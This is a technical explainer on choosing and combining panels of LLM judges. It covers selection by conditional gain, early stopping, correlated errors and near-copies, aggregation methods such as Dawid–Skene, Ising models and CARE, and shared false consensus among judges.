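Suppose the current judges all mark 100 answers as correct, and 70 of them really are. The panel gives each answer a 0.70 probability of being correct, so its prediction error on these cases is 0.70 × 0.30 = 0.21. A candidate judge then marks 60 of the answers as correct and 40 as incorrect. Of the 60, 54 really are correct, and of the 40, 16 are. The predictions become 0.90 and 0.40, and the error falls to 0.6 × 0.09 + 0.4 × 0.24 = 0.15, a conditional gain of 0.06. If 70% of the answers had been correct in both groups, the predictions would have stayed at 0.70 and the gain would have been 0, even for a candidate that is accurate overall.

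Zhu and colleagues also let the team declare slices, which are subsets of cases such as adversarial prompts. After choosing the general panel, they repeat the search within each slice. A candidate can then have one of three roles:

- A copy adds too little everywhere, so the team doesn't call it.
- A complement adds enough across all cases and joins the general panel.
- A specialist adds enough on one slice, and the team calls it only there.

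A judge can be both a complement and a specialist, and its role may change when the team adds another judge. In live use, the team must be able to recognise a slice before it calls the specialist, so it can't use human labels to define slices.

### What the method saved

The experiments used up to seven judges per task. Most were open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, some since superseded, and the strongest was DeepSeek V4 Flash. Two tasks also had a cheap automatic check. The threshold was 0.005, and the main results did not include a penalty for cost. The table shows average prediction error on the test cases over ten random splits. In the last column, a fitted model weights the verdicts of all the judges.

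| Task | Best single judge | Chosen panel | Calls per case | All judges, fitted weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning in maths solutions (GSM8K) | 0.235 | 0.214 | 2.90 | 0.196 |
| Programs that pass only the public tests (MBPP) | 0.023 | 0.010 | 1.70 | 0.007 |
| Unsafe replies (JailbreakBench) | 0.118 | 0.109 | 2.29 | 0.107 |
| Adversarial pairs of answers (LLMBar) | 0.218 | 0.188 | 3.46 | 0.180 |
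| Pairs of answers (RewardBench) | 0.031 | 0.029 | 1.80 | 0.020 |
| Pairs of chatbot replies (Arena100K) | 0.232 | 0.232 | 1.00 | 0.229 |
| Quality of summaries (SummEval) | 0.045 | 0.045 | 1.00 | 0.045 |
| Hard maths answers (MATH-500) | 0.073 | 0.068 | 1.70 | 0.054 |

The chosen panels improved most over a single judge on LLMBar, where accuracy rose from 68.2% to 73.3%. On Arena100K and SummEval, the method stopped at one judge. It also stopped after one step on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, because running the unit tests settled every case.

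Early stopping saved money in these experiments, but calling every judge and fitting weights gave a lower error on all eight tasks. The difference was negligible for summaries, while the error was 31% lower on RewardBench and 21% lower on MATH-500. Zhu and colleagues accept that a team should call the full panel on tasks like these two if it can afford to. The full panel's advantage depends on having enough labels to fit the weights.

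The best of the simpler selection rules had slightly lower errors than the chosen panel on GSM8K, RewardBench and MATH-500, with roughly the same number of calls. The roles helped more on JailbreakBench and LLMBar, but the chosen panels also made more calls there.

Raising the threshold usually saved calls at the price of a higher error:

| Task | Calls, τ = 0.001 | Error | Calls, τ = 0.005 | Error | Calls, τ = 0.020 | Error |
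|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 3.10 | 0.213 | 2.90 | 0.214 | 1.30 | 0.232 |
| MBPP | 1.80 | 0.008 | 1.70 | 0.010 | 1.10 | 0.021 |
| JailbreakBench | 3.68 | 0.108 | 2.29 | 0.109 | 1.00 | 0.118 |
| LLMBar | 4.10 | 0.195 | 3.46 | 0.188 | 2.00 | 0.183 |
| MATH-500 | 2.70 | 0.062 | 1.70 | 0.068 | 1.00 | 0.073 |

LLMBar is the exception, because two judges gave a lower error there than four. Some of the judges that cleared the lower thresholds were therefore making the predictions worse. With a DeepSeek call priced at five times a call to a local model, a cost penalty of λ = 0.005 cut spending on LLMBar by about a third and slightly lowered the error. The same penalty halved spending on JailbreakBench but raised the error from 0.109 to 0.117.

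Another test added four exact copies of the DeepSeek judge to the candidates, and the chosen panels did not change. A method that called every judge and weighted each by its estimated reliability counted the copied votes again, and its error on LLMBar rose from 0.206 to 0.286. Exact copies are an easy test, however, because they never split a group of cases, so their gain is exactly 0.

Two prompts for the same model are more realistic near-copies. With two prompts for each of five models, using all ten judges in the table of patterns gave 56.7% accuracy on LLMBar, while the chosen panels reached 71.4% with an average of 3.64 calls per case. These panels kept some second prompts as specialists, so sharing a model with another judge is not enough reason to exclude a judge without measuring its gain.

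### Noisy gains and lucky candidates

The gains that decide when to stop are often smaller than the error in measuring them. For a well-calibrated panel and a small gain, the standard error of the estimated gain is roughly

2 × √(gain × current prediction error / validation cases)

On JailbreakBench, the validation set had about 75 cases and the prediction error was about 0.12. If a judge's true gain were 0.005, the threshold, the estimated gain would have a standard error of about 0.006. A gain of that size would need nearly 400 validation cases to be two standard errors above zero.

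The chosen panels varied accordingly. When Zhu and colleagues selected panels using half the labelled cases, the error on LLMBar hardly changed, but only about a quarter of the calls that appeared in either plan appeared in both. On MBPP, the error tripled. Zhu and colleagues suggest keeping only the calls that recur in at least half of the random splits. No specialist met that standard on JailbreakBench, where the general panel had a slightly higher error than the best single judge. The improvement in the table therefore came from specialists that did not reliably recur.

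Comparing many candidates makes this worse. Suppose six candidates each have a true gain of 0.002, well short of the 0.005 threshold. With 75 validation cases, each has about a one in five chance of appearing to clear it. If their measurement errors were independent, the chance that at least one would appear to clear it would be about 74%. As with the pair that has the lowest measured φ, the winner's result probably looks better than it really is. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) calculates the size of this effect for systems that keep whichever proposed change scores best. A change that does harm equal to one standard error still looks helpful about 16% of the time, and when it does, the estimate is too high by an average of 1.53 standard errors.

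A sensible precaution is to require the lower confidence bound of the gain, after costs, to exceed the threshold. Suppose a candidate has an estimated gain of 0.020 on a panel with a prediction error of 0.12. With 300 validation cases, the one-sided 95% lower bound is 0.011, so the team adds the candidate. With 75 cases, the bound is 0.001, so the team doesn't. If the team is comparing six candidates, it can divide the 5% error allowance by six, which lowers the 300-case bound to 0.006. This rule will reject some useful judges when labels are scarce, but little is lost by leaving out a judge with a small gain.

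In a companion paper, *A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels* (2026), the same three researchers recommend a milder version based on one standard error when a team has only a few dozen labels. With more labels, they suggest using a quarter to rank the judges, half to fit the combining rule and a quarter as validation cases for choosing between the resulting panels. They also advise comparing fewer panels when there are few validation cases, because the possible loss from picking the wrong panel grows with √(log m / n), where m is the number of panels and n the number of validation cases. By that formula, choosing among 42 panels takes 3.4 times as many validation cases as choosing among three, for the same possible loss.

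These precautions don't remove the need for test cases that were not used for selection, but setting those cases aside leaves fewer to select with. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026), which studies the same bias in model leaderboards, finds that halving the number of tasks makes the bias about √2 times as large.

### Judges that help only together

A search that adds one judge at a time can stop too early. This is clearest with a majority vote, where adding a second judge of the same quality doesn't improve accuracy, but adding a second and a third together does. A team that stopped as soon as a new judge failed to raise majority accuracy would therefore end up with only one judge. Zhu and colleagues avoid this particular problem by using patterns of verdicts instead of a majority.

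Their method can still miss useful pairs of judges, because a disagreement between two judges may be informative even when neither verdict is useful alone. They therefore tested every remaining pair after each search stopped. On LLMBar and MBPP, no pair cleared the threshold in any of the ten splits. On JailbreakBench, a pair cleared it in three splits, and in two splits when the near-copies were included. The largest gain was 0.012.

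Testing pairs is a reasonable final step if there are only a few candidates. Twenty candidates make 190 pairs, so at least one pair is much more likely to look good by chance. The lower confidence bound should account for the number of pairs tested.

### Stopping case by case

A team can also set a maximum panel size and stop calling judges on a case once the remaining votes can't change the result. On a two-label task with five judges, three matching votes make a majority, so any remaining calls are unnecessary. With more labels, the team can stop once the leading label is ahead of the runner-up by more than the number of votes left.

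Li and Li (2026) prove in *From Discovery to Decision* that this rule always gives the same verdict as the full vote, even if the votes are correlated, so it also repeats the full vote's mistakes. No rule with this guarantee can stop earlier without assumptions about the remaining votes, and none can save more than half the calls. In their tests, which sampled one model up to 16 times per question, the rule saved 28% to 30% of calls.

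Stopping early saves more calls when judges are correlated, because they agree more often. For five judges who are each right 70% of the time, the average number of calls is 3.89 if they err independently and 3.52 under the beta-binomial model with φ = 0.4. In *EMS*, Liu, Yao and colleagues (2026) applied the rule to nine models from seven developers, which answered questions instead of judging answers. The rule cut the average number of calls from nine to 5.84, close to the minimum of five, and average accuracy stayed at 87.0%. The researchers called the models most likely to agree with the final answer first. Since the order can't change the verdict, a team could also start with the cheapest judges.

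Calling judges one at a time takes longer than calling them all at once. As a compromise, Liu and colleagues call a bare majority of the panel together, then the rest one by one. Stopping early also leaves gaps in the record of verdicts, which distorts later measurements of φ. A team can avoid this by running the whole panel on a random sample of cases.

It may be tempting to spend the saved calls on extra votes for the closest cases. That helps only where the judges are usually right. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026), one judge was wrong on most runs for about a fifth of the rubric items. On those items, one vote was right 10.5% of the time and a majority of seven only 2.4%. (The researchers used the same nine runs to identify these items, so the figures overstate how steeply accuracy falls.)

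### Why early agreement is weak evidence

Other stopping rules save more calls by estimating how likely the leading answer is to win. Adaptive-Consistency (2023), which *Self-Consistency from Only Two Samples* (2026) builds on, gives the leader's true share of votes a beta distribution based on the counts so far and stops when the probability that this share exceeds one half is high enough. After four matching votes and none against, that probability is 1 − 0.5⁵, or 96.9%. The rule in *Optimal Bayesian Stopping for Efficient Inference of Consistent LLM Answers* (2026) also stops once the leading answer's posterior probability (its probability given the votes so far) passes a set level. A simpler rule, one of several that *BARS* (2026) compares, stops when the last few answers are identical.

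These rules suit repeated runs of one model, which are independent once the case is fixed. They estimate which answer the model gives most often, but a panel designer usually wants to know how likely the verdict is to be correct. Multiplying the evidence from each judge as if their errors were independent makes that probability far too high. The table shows how often a unanimous verdict is right on a two-label task when each judge is right 70% of the time.

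| Unanimous votes | If errors are independent | φ = 0.4, beta-binomial |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 92.7% | 80.4% |
| 4 | 96.7% | 82.8% |
| 5 | 98.6% | 84.5% |
| 9 | 99.95% | 88.5% |

A rule that assumes independence and requires 95% confidence would stop after four matching votes, although such verdicts are right only 83% of the time. Under the beta-binomial model, even nine matching votes would not reach 95%. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) proves that when judges' votes share a hidden cause, a method that wrongly assumes independence can remain worse than the best possible one however many judges vote.

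Rerunning a panel doesn't reveal correlated errors. In *The Judge Knows When It Knows*, all 31 verdicts that passed a confidence check stayed the same when the researchers reran the panel. Yet judges with different models or prompts agreed with one another three to four times more strongly than with the real outcomes.

A team that wants to stop once a result seems likely enough to be right can use labelled cases to check how often the same partial vote was right. Without that check, it is safer to stop only when the remaining votes can't change the result. Li and Li tried statistical stopping rules on 1,200 sets of answers. These rules saved more calls than the safer approach but changed between 1 and 22 of the final answers.

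### When to measure again

The chosen panel size and membership are valid only for the judges, prompts and cases used to choose them. A new version of any judge needs to be measured again, even if it is more accurate, because its errors may overlap more with the other judges' errors. If nothing else has changed, the team can rerun only that judge on the stored labelled cases and compute its φ with each of the other members. With five judges and 1,000 cases, this takes 1,000 calls instead of 5,000. The team can then use the admission test to check whether the new version still raises n_eff and to identify any other members that no longer do.

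A provider may also change a model without changing its name. Li and colleagues note that the model names they requested don't prove which versions the service ran. A change in how often two judges agree on live cases is one warning sign, and measuring it needs no labels. If a pair that agreed on 80% of 2,000 cases one week agrees on 76% of 2,000 similar cases the next, the drop is about three times its standard error. The drop doesn't show which judge changed or whether accuracy fell, so it should prompt a labelled check. If both judges change in the same way, their agreement may not drop.

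Old labelled cases can be reused to compare the accuracy of a judge and its update if the current judge had the top score on those cases and nobody used them to develop the update. The current judge was probably chosen partly because of luck on those cases, which inflates its score. *When the Winner's Curse Protects* (2026) proves that, under these conditions, the inflation favours the current model in a direct comparison, so a worse update passes the test no more often than the test's stated error rate. However, a real improvement is easier to miss, and the proof covers the accuracy of one model, not its correlation with the rest of a panel.

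A new task needs new labelled cases, and so does a substantial change in the mix of cases. On LLMBar, Zhu and colleagues found that panels chosen mainly on adversarial cases worked well on mostly natural ones, but not the other way round. Panel rankings can change even between samples from the same source. When Li and colleagues ranked panels by spectral diversity on two halves of the AlphaNLI cases, the rankings correlated at only 0.37 to 0.55, compared with 0.92 to 0.94 on MNLI. Changing the prompt, rubric or answer order can also alter the judges' errors, so they should be measured again after such a change. If the change affects what counts as correct, the old gold labels need checking first.

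## Combining votes that are correlated

A panel needs a rule for combining its judges' verdicts into one. A majority vote requires no labels, but it gives the least accurate judge the same weight as the most accurate and counts two nearly identical judges as two independent votes. The standard methods of correcting for unequal accuracy assume that judges err independently, so they can do worse than a majority vote when errors are correlated.

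### Weighting votes by accuracy

Suppose a task has two equally common labels, the judges err independently, and we know that a judge is right with probability *p*. The best rule then gives its vote a weight equal to its log-odds of being right:

weight = log[p / (1 − p)]

The rule adds up the weights behind each label and picks the label with the larger total. A judge that is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.20, one that is right 70% of the time gets 0.85, and one that is right 50% of the time gets 0. A judge that is right only 30% of the time gets −0.85, so its vote counts for the opposite label.

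On a panel with one judge that is 90% accurate and two that are 70% accurate, the weaker pair has a combined weight of 1.69, too little to outvote the strong judge. The weighted vote is therefore right 90% of the time, compared with 86.8% for a simple majority. Weights proportional to accuracy would not help, because the weaker pair would outvote the strong judge by 1.4 to 0.9. The gap in weight between the two sides also gives the probability that the verdict is right. When the strong judge disagrees with the other two, the gap is 0.50, so its verdict has a 62% chance of being right.

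Many judges are more reliable on one label than on the other, and *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* gives the weights for such judges. For example, a lenient judge might pass 95% of correct answers and 70% of incorrect ones. A pass from this judge adds log(0.95/0.70) = 0.31 to the score for "correct", and a fail subtracts log(0.30/0.05) = 1.79, almost six times as much.

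These weights come from labelled cases, and small samples can distort them. A judge that was right on all 20 cases would get an infinite weight. Adding one to each of its counts of right and wrong verdicts lowers the weight to log(21/1) = 3.04.

### Estimating accuracy without labels

The Dawid–Skene method, which Kohli tried on the nine-judge panel, needs only the judges' votes. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) sets out the calculation for language models:

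1. Guess the correct label for every case, usually by majority vote.
2. Treat the guesses as gold labels. Count how common each label is, and how often each judge gives each verdict when a particular label is correct.
3. Use these rates to compute the probability of each label for every case. Multiply the label's overall share by the probability of each judge's verdict given that label, then rescale so that the results add up to 1.
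4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers settle. Instead of a firm guess, each case now counts towards each label in proportion to its probability.

Suppose step 2 finds that half the answers are correct. Judge A passes 90% of the correct answers and 20% of the incorrect ones, judge B passes 80% and 40%, and judge C is the lenient judge above. On one answer, A votes fail while B and C vote pass. If the answer is correct, these votes have probability 0.10 × 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.076. If it is incorrect, they have probability 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.70 = 0.224. The answer's chance of being correct is 0.076/(0.076 + 0.224), or about 25%, so the method marks it incorrect even though two of the three judges passed it.

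Dawid–Skene works well when its assumptions hold. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) tested it on twelve simulated annotators with independent errors, two of whom were usually wrong. With three votes per item, Dawid–Skene labeled 88.2% of items correctly, compared with 81.2% for both a majority vote and a vote weighted by reliability. When mediocre annotators replaced the two bad ones, its advantage shrank to about three percentage points.

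The method also assumes that each case has one true label. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) reports that, on two sets of human safety ratings, the method assigned labels with more than 99% confidence to 92% and 98% of items because it treated legitimate disagreement between raters as incompetence. *Who can we trust?*, by Qian, Sun and colleagues, takes a similar approach to pairwise comparisons, estimating each judge's reliability and the ranking of the outputs together, without labels.

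### How near-copies cause overconfidence

Suppose a panel has one judge, B, that is right 80% of the time, and three copies of another model that is right 70% of the time. The copies always agree with one another, and their errors are independent of B's. When B disagrees with them, the three copies are right with probability

0.7 × 0.2 / (0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8) = 37%

so we should follow B. A log-odds vote counts the copies as three separate witnesses:

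0.7³ × 0.2 / (0.7³ × 0.2 + 0.3³ × 0.8) = 76%

It picks the wrong side and reports 76% confidence in it, even though it has the correct accuracy for every judge.

Dawid–Skene does even worse. The copies win every majority vote, so step 1 treats their verdicts as the truth. Step 2 then estimates the copies' accuracy at 100% and B's at 62%, the rate at which B agrees with them. The method stops there and assigns 100% probability to verdicts that are right 70% of the time.

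The problem remains with real judges, even though they are not exact copies of each other. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Dawid–Skene and accuracy weighting closed at most 11% of the gap to independent voting.

### Modelling pairs of judges

*Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation* borrows a model from physics in which neighbouring magnets influence one another. In this Ising model, J_j is 1 if judge j votes positive and 0 if it votes negative. For each true label, a pattern of votes has probability proportional to

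exp(Σ h_j J_j + Σ W_jk J_j J_k)

where the second sum covers every pair of judges. The number h_j sets how readily judge j votes positive, and the coupling W_jk sets how strongly judges j and k tend to vote positive together. If every coupling is 0, the judges are independent once the label is fixed.

If the couplings are the same for both labels, the pair terms cancel when we compare the labels, and the best rule is still a weighted vote, but with weights that account for the overlap. A team with labelled cases can fit these weights jointly by logistic regression. In the example above, the fit would divide a single judge's weight of 0.85 among the three copies, and B would win. If the couplings differ between labels, the best rule also needs a term for each pair of judges.

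The main theorem concerns an extreme version of this second situation. Every judge votes positive half the time, whatever the true label is. On positive cases the judges mostly vote the same way, whether positive or negative, and on negative cases they split about evenly. A single vote therefore gives no information about the label, so a rule that assumes independence always picks the more common label. If the labels are equally common, that rule is wrong half the time, however many judges vote. If a rule instead uses only how lopsided the vote is, its error rate approaches zero as the panel grows.

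A second theorem covers the more realistic case of judges that are individually better than chance. Suppose half of a set of comments are toxic. On harmless comments, about 30% of a huge panel votes "toxic". On nine-tenths of the toxic comments, 93% of the panel votes "toxic", but on the other tenth, perhaps because of sarcasm, only 7% does. Each judge is right on 70% of harmless comments and 84% of toxic ones. A rule that assumes independence treats the 7% vote as overwhelming evidence that a comment is harmless, so it errs on 5% of all comments however many judges vote. The best rule labels these comments toxic, because harmless comments never get so few "toxic" votes. A panel of five could not use this rule, because even five independent judges would all vote "harmless" on 17% of harmless comments.

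The researchers tested the models on real votes without using gold labels to fit them. A later poster of *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* gives these accuracies for ten judges from four companies:

| Task | Weighted vote assuming independence | Ising, same couplings for both labels | Ising, separate couplings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance of a passage | 82.0% | 89.9% | 91.2% |
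| Toxicity of a comment | 69.4% | 78.0% | 79.2% |
| Correctness of a summary | 73.7% | 80.6% | 80.1% |

Most of the gain comes from the version with shared couplings, which only weights the votes better. Separate couplings add at most 1.3 points and lose half a point on summaries. They also need many more estimates. For ten judges, the full model has 110 fields and couplings, while an independence-based model has 20 error rates. The original experiments, with six judges, used up to 1,000 to 3,000 unlabelled cases to fit the models and found gains of 7 to 8 points. None of these comparisons includes the best single judge, so they don't show that the panel was worth its cost.

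### Modelling hidden common causes

Judges may also err together because the same feature of an answer, such as its length, sways all of them. *CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) models the judges' scores as depending on the answer's hidden quality and on one or more hidden confounders, which are influences other than quality.

The method starts from the inverse of the scores' covariance matrix, which shows how two judges remain linked once we know all the other judges' scores. It splits this matrix into two parts. One contains a few direct links between particular judges, and the other contains influences that affect many judges at once. There are two ways to continue from there:

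- CARE-SVD, designed for continuous scores, takes the strongest shared influence as quality and weights the judges by how closely they follow it.
- CARE-Tensor, designed for labels and preferences, sorts the judges into three groups whose remaining errors are unrelated. From the way scores vary across the three groups, it works out how each judge scores good and bad answers with and without the confounder. It then computes the probability that an answer is good.

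Without labels, the scores alone cannot identify which hidden influence is quality. CARE assumes that it is the strongest one. If length affects the judges' scores more than quality does, CARE will treat length as quality and amplify the bias it is meant to remove. Zhao and colleagues suggest using a small set of human ratings as a check when the assumption that quality is the strongest influence is in doubt.

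The judges were 11 to 20 small open models, with at most 14 billion parameters each. CARE-SVD had the lowest average error on all six scoring tasks. The headline 26.8% reduction in error is relative to a majority vote on one dataset, where a plain average already did much better than the vote. Compared with the best alternative on each task, CARE-SVD reduced error by 3% to 25%. The next table shows accuracy on the other six tasks.

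| Task | Majority vote | Dawid–Skene | CARE-SVD | CARE-Tensor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena preferences | 51.7% | 54.6% | 58.0% | 56.4% |
| Toxic comments | 69.1% | 73.5% | 77.8% | 74.9% |
| PKU, better answer | 70.1% | 55.1% | 69.1% | 77.9% |
| PKU, safer answer | 69.8% | 54.8% | 69.0% | 73.1% |
| SHP preferences | 62.6% | 61.2% | 54.3% | 69.5% |
| Summary preferences | 60.0% | 70.5% | 69.5% | 81.4% |

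CARE-Tensor beat the majority vote on all six tasks, by 3 to 21 points. CARE-SVD did worse than the majority vote on three, including by eight points on SHP. Dawid–Skene gained more than ten points on summaries but lost 15 on both PKU tasks. A team without labels can't tell which of these outcomes it is getting, so it needs some labels to check even a method that runs without them.

The hidden factors can also help diagnose why judges' votes are correlated. On a set of peer reviews, one factor had a correlation of 0.49 with review length, which suggests that length influenced several judges at once.

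### Weights from the inverse correlation matrix

With labelled cases, a team can calculate weights from the table of error correlations. If the judges have equal error rates and R is the matrix of pairwise φ values, the weighted average with the lowest variance uses

w = R⁻¹1

scaled to add up to 1, where **1** is a column of ones. If error rates differ, the covariance matrix takes the place of R. Suppose A and A′ are near-copies with φ = 0.9, and each has a φ of 0.4 with B. The weights are 26% each for A and A′ and 48% for B, so the near-copies roughly share one vote.

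Inverting the matrix magnifies small errors in it. Suppose A and A′ are interchangeable, but in the sample A has a φ of 0.42 with B and A′ has a φ of 0.38, a gap that is common with 200 labelled cases. The weights become 16% for A and 36% for A′. If the two judges are closer copies of each other, one can get a negative weight, so that its vote counts against its own verdict. Pulling every φ part of the way towards the panel's average, or ruling out negative weights, makes the weights more stable.

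The results on real data are mixed. In *JudgeMoE* (2026), weights computed from the covariance of judges' errors on validation cases performed best among weightings that stay the same for every case. But Kohli's weights for reducing correlated error helped on RewardBench and hurt on AlphaNLI.

### Keeping every judge or only the best five

A team that wants reliable probabilities, and has labels to calibrate them, may have reason to keep weak judges. Yanran Li (2026) argues for this in *Calibrate, Don't Curate*, using four sets of answer pairs and panels of 38 to 174 judges, many of them reward models (models trained to score answers). Li combines the votes using log-odds weights, then uses half the cases to fit a curve that converts the result into a calibrated probability. Li scores these probabilities by log loss, the average of −log(probability given to the correct label). Lower is better,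 and always answering 50% scores 0.693.

| Test set | Judges | Log loss, all judges | Log loss, five most accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeBench | 38 | 0.016 | 0.019 |
| RewardBench | 104 | 0.006 | 0.007 |
| RewardBench 2 | 174 | 0.006 | 0.013 |
| LLMBar | 53 | 0.012 | 0.014 |

Li explains the result with a theorem that adding a judge can't raise an ideal predictor's expected loss. Such a predictor, like the optimal decoder described earlier, uses how often each label is correct for every pattern of votes, and it can always ignore the extra vote. Li states the theorem for judges that are independent given the label, but the proof does not use that assumption. A second theorem, in which the error rate shrinks exponentially as judges are added, does need it.

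Independence matters in practice because Li's combining rule, unlike the ideal predictor, adds up log-odds as if the judges were independent. The calibration curve can reduce overconfidence on average, but it receives only the total, so it can't distinguish nine near-copies from nine different judges whose weights add up to the same number.

The reported losses are also implausibly low. A loss of 0.016 means that the predictor typically gave the correct answer a probability of 98.4%, on a benchmark where the same panel's weighted vote was right 73.9% of the time. After calibration, accuracy on JudgeBench rose to 100%, even for a plain majority vote that had been right 70.4% of the time. The calibration barely changed the order of the cases (the rank correlation was 0.94). If the correct label varied from case to case, a calibration curve that kept the order could not correct the cases where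 most judges chose the wrong answer.

Most likely, every case had the same label. For the judges Li added, the program recorded whether a verdict matched the correct side, not whether the judge had chosen A or B. If "1" means "the better answer" in every case, the calibration curve only has to predict 1. A predictor that always answered 99.9%, whatever the judges chose, would score 0.001, better than any panel in the table. Several of Li's more flexible calibration methods scored exactly 0.001 on all four sets. Li attributes this to overfitting, but an overfitted curve should do badly on held-out cases. If this explanation is right, we can learn little from the table about whether weak judges help.

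The results before calibration don't have this problem, and the smaller panels do better in them. On JudgeBench, the five most accurate judges were right 79.3% of the time with a loss of 0.589, while all 38 were right 73.9% of the time with a loss of 1.224, which is much worse than the loss from always answering 50%. The full panel's confidence was at least 90% on 87% of the cases, but it was right on only 77.7% of those, which is the overconfidence that near-copies cause.

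Zhu and colleagues' stopping experiments give better evidence for keeping weak judges. Calling every judge and fitting weights gave lower errors than the selected panels, though in much smaller pools. Small panels are still better when the output is a majority verdict, which can't give weak judges less weight, or when every extra call costs money. Li's comparison mostly reused verdicts that came with the benchmarks rather than making new calls.

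### How many labels a combining rule needs

The ideal predictor in Li's theorem is a full lookup table of vote patterns. On a two-label task, an eighth judge doubles the table from 128 patterns to 256 but adds only one weight to a weighted vote. In their companion paper, Zhu and colleagues measured the effect of this difference when labels are limited. They compared the table with simple weighted models on four datasets, using 20 to 800 labels for fitting. They allowed each approach up to seven judges and used separate validation cases to choose the number.

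The weighted models had lower squared error in 16 of the 20 combinations of dataset and label budget. In 11 of the 20, the 95% interval for the difference excluded zero.

| Dataset | Labels for fitting | Error, table of patterns | Error, weighted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 50 | 0.0259 | 0.0238 |
| RewardBench | 800 | 0.0251 | 0.0225 |
| LLMBar | 20 | 0.2257 | 0.2285 |
| LLMBar | 300 | 0.2031 | 0.1857 |
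| Quality of summaries | 800 | 0.0454 | 0.0435 |
| Arena100K | 400 | 0.2331 | 0.2324 |

The margins on the last two datasets are small. Even with the largest label budgets, the chosen tables used an average of 2.5 to 4.1 judges, because bigger tables had too many patterns with few or no labelled cases. The budgets also exclude the labels used for ranking judges and for validation. On LLMBar these took another 200 cases, so the "20-label" setting used 220.

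A table is worth the labels it needs only when combinations of votes carry information that the separate votes do not. Zhu and colleagues built an artificial task of this kind, where the label depended on whether the number of positive votes among six was odd or even, a rule that no weighted sum can represent. The table's error fell from 0.224 to 0.061 as the number of labels grew from 16 to 1,024. On the real datasets, adding a term for each pair of judges to the weighted model did not lower its error, which is consistent with the small benefit of separate couplings in the Ising experiments.

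A team with a few hundred labels should therefore start with a regularised weighted model, which keeps the weights from growing too large, and compare it with the majority vote and the best single judge. It should add pair terms or a table only if they clearly do better on validation cases.

### When one judge breaks

When a panel averages scores, one judge's failure can also distort the result. Suppose two judges give an answer a 4, and the third replies in a format the program can't read, so the program records a 0. The average drops to 2.67, while the median stays at 4.

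*ROPOLL* (Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky, 2026) replaces the average with the geometric median. If each judge scores several criteria, its scores form a point in space, and the geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the judges' points. The calculation starts from the average. Each step weights every judge by 1 divided by its distance from the current point, then moves to the weighted average, and the steps repeat until the point stops moving. A judge far from the others ends up with little influence.

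Across 13 open models, unreadable replies averaged 0.6% on one dataset and 3.4% on another, where the smallest model failed on 33% of cases. The researchers then deliberately corrupted up to half of the scores. When they replaced scores with random mixtures of the lowest and highest marks, the geometric median's error was about 19% lower than the average's. When they inserted values far outside the scale, it was up to a thousand times lower.

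The larger figure matters less in practice because a simple range check would reject the out-of-scale scores that produce it. The paper also proves that one broken judge can distort the average without limit, whatever the panel's size, but only with scores outside the scale. On a scale from 0 to 5, one of three judges can move the average by at most 1.67 points. Recording unreadable replies as missing rather than as 0 prevents the most common failure without a new averaging method.

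Robust averaging is less precise than plain averaging when no judge is broken. If three judges' errors are normally distributed, the variance of their median is about 35% higher than that of their mean. Robust averaging also fails once at least half the judges are broken, which means two in a panel of three. If each of three judges fails independently on 3.4% of cases, at least two fail together on about 0.3% of cases. If their failures have a φ of 0.4, perhaps because they fail on the same long prompts, that figure is at least 1.4%.

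The theory also assumes that working judges are right on average. If all three judges score an answer one point too high, their average, median and geometric median will also be one point too high.

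## Mistakes the whole panel shares

When every judge gives the same wrong verdict, the votes look the same as they would if that verdict were right. A common safeguard is to send disagreements to a person, but this misses these errors because the judges agree. In the nine-judge study, 9.1% of the unanimous verdicts were wrong.

When every judge on a panel makes the same mistake, adding another judge helps only if it disagrees. The others still outvote it, so its dissent can only flag the case for review. Under the beta-binomial model, if each judge is right 70% of the time and the correlation between any two judges' errors is φ = 0.4, three judges would be unanimously wrong on 122 of 1,000 cases and split on 378. Nine judges would be unanimously wrong on 42 and split on 631. The larger panel therefore exposes 80 of the smaller panel's unanimous errors, but leaves 253 more cases to review.

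*LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026) measured how often four models from four families gave the same wrong answer when solving problems instead of grading. This happened on none of the 60 competition maths problems, 3.0% of graduate science questions (GPQA) and 14.3% of MMLU-Pro questions. The panel's accuracy was only 37% on GPQA and 46% on MMLU-Pro, well below what such models usually reach, so the exact rates may be unreliable.

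### Measuring false consensus

In *JuryProbe*, Zhou and Lin (2026) studied shared mistakes in fact-checking. They made false versions of true claims from FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, by changing a number or swapping a name. Three small open models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 12B) judged each claim true or false without seeing any source. All three accepted the false claim that the film *Pacific Rim* came out on July 14, 2013, two days after the real date.

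Zhou and Lin computed the correlation between judges on the false claims only. A correlation over all claims can make independent errors look correlated. Suppose two judges each accept every true claim and, independently, half of the false ones. If half the claims are true, each judge is wrong 25% of the time and both are wrong 12.5% of the time, so the correlation between their errors (φ) is 0.33 over all claims but 0 over the false claims alone.

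They also computed the false-consensus lift, which is the share of false claims that all the judges accept, divided by the share expected if the judges missed them independently.

| | Changed numbers | Swapped names |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between judges' misses | 0.40 | 0.37 |
| False claims that all three accepted | 15.9% | 3.1% |
| Expected if misses were independent | 5.1% | 0.17% |
| False-consensus lift | 3.1 | 18.1 |

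The correlations cover all 300 false claims of each kind. The other rows leave out claims that GPT-4o also failed to reject, since these may be too obscure. With those claims included, the lifts are 2.7 and 13.2.

A higher lift does not mean that shared mistakes do more harm. The judges unanimously accepted far fewer of the false claims with swapped names, but lift is higher for these claims because independent judges would almost never all miss one. For a third kind of false claim, the lift of 55 came from a single claim that every judge accepted.

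In one test, larger judges shared more mistakes than smaller ones. Of 190 false claims from SciFact, a set of scientific claims, the panel of smaller models unanimously accepted 10. A panel of models with 27 to 72 billion parameters, from the same three families, unanimously accepted 21.

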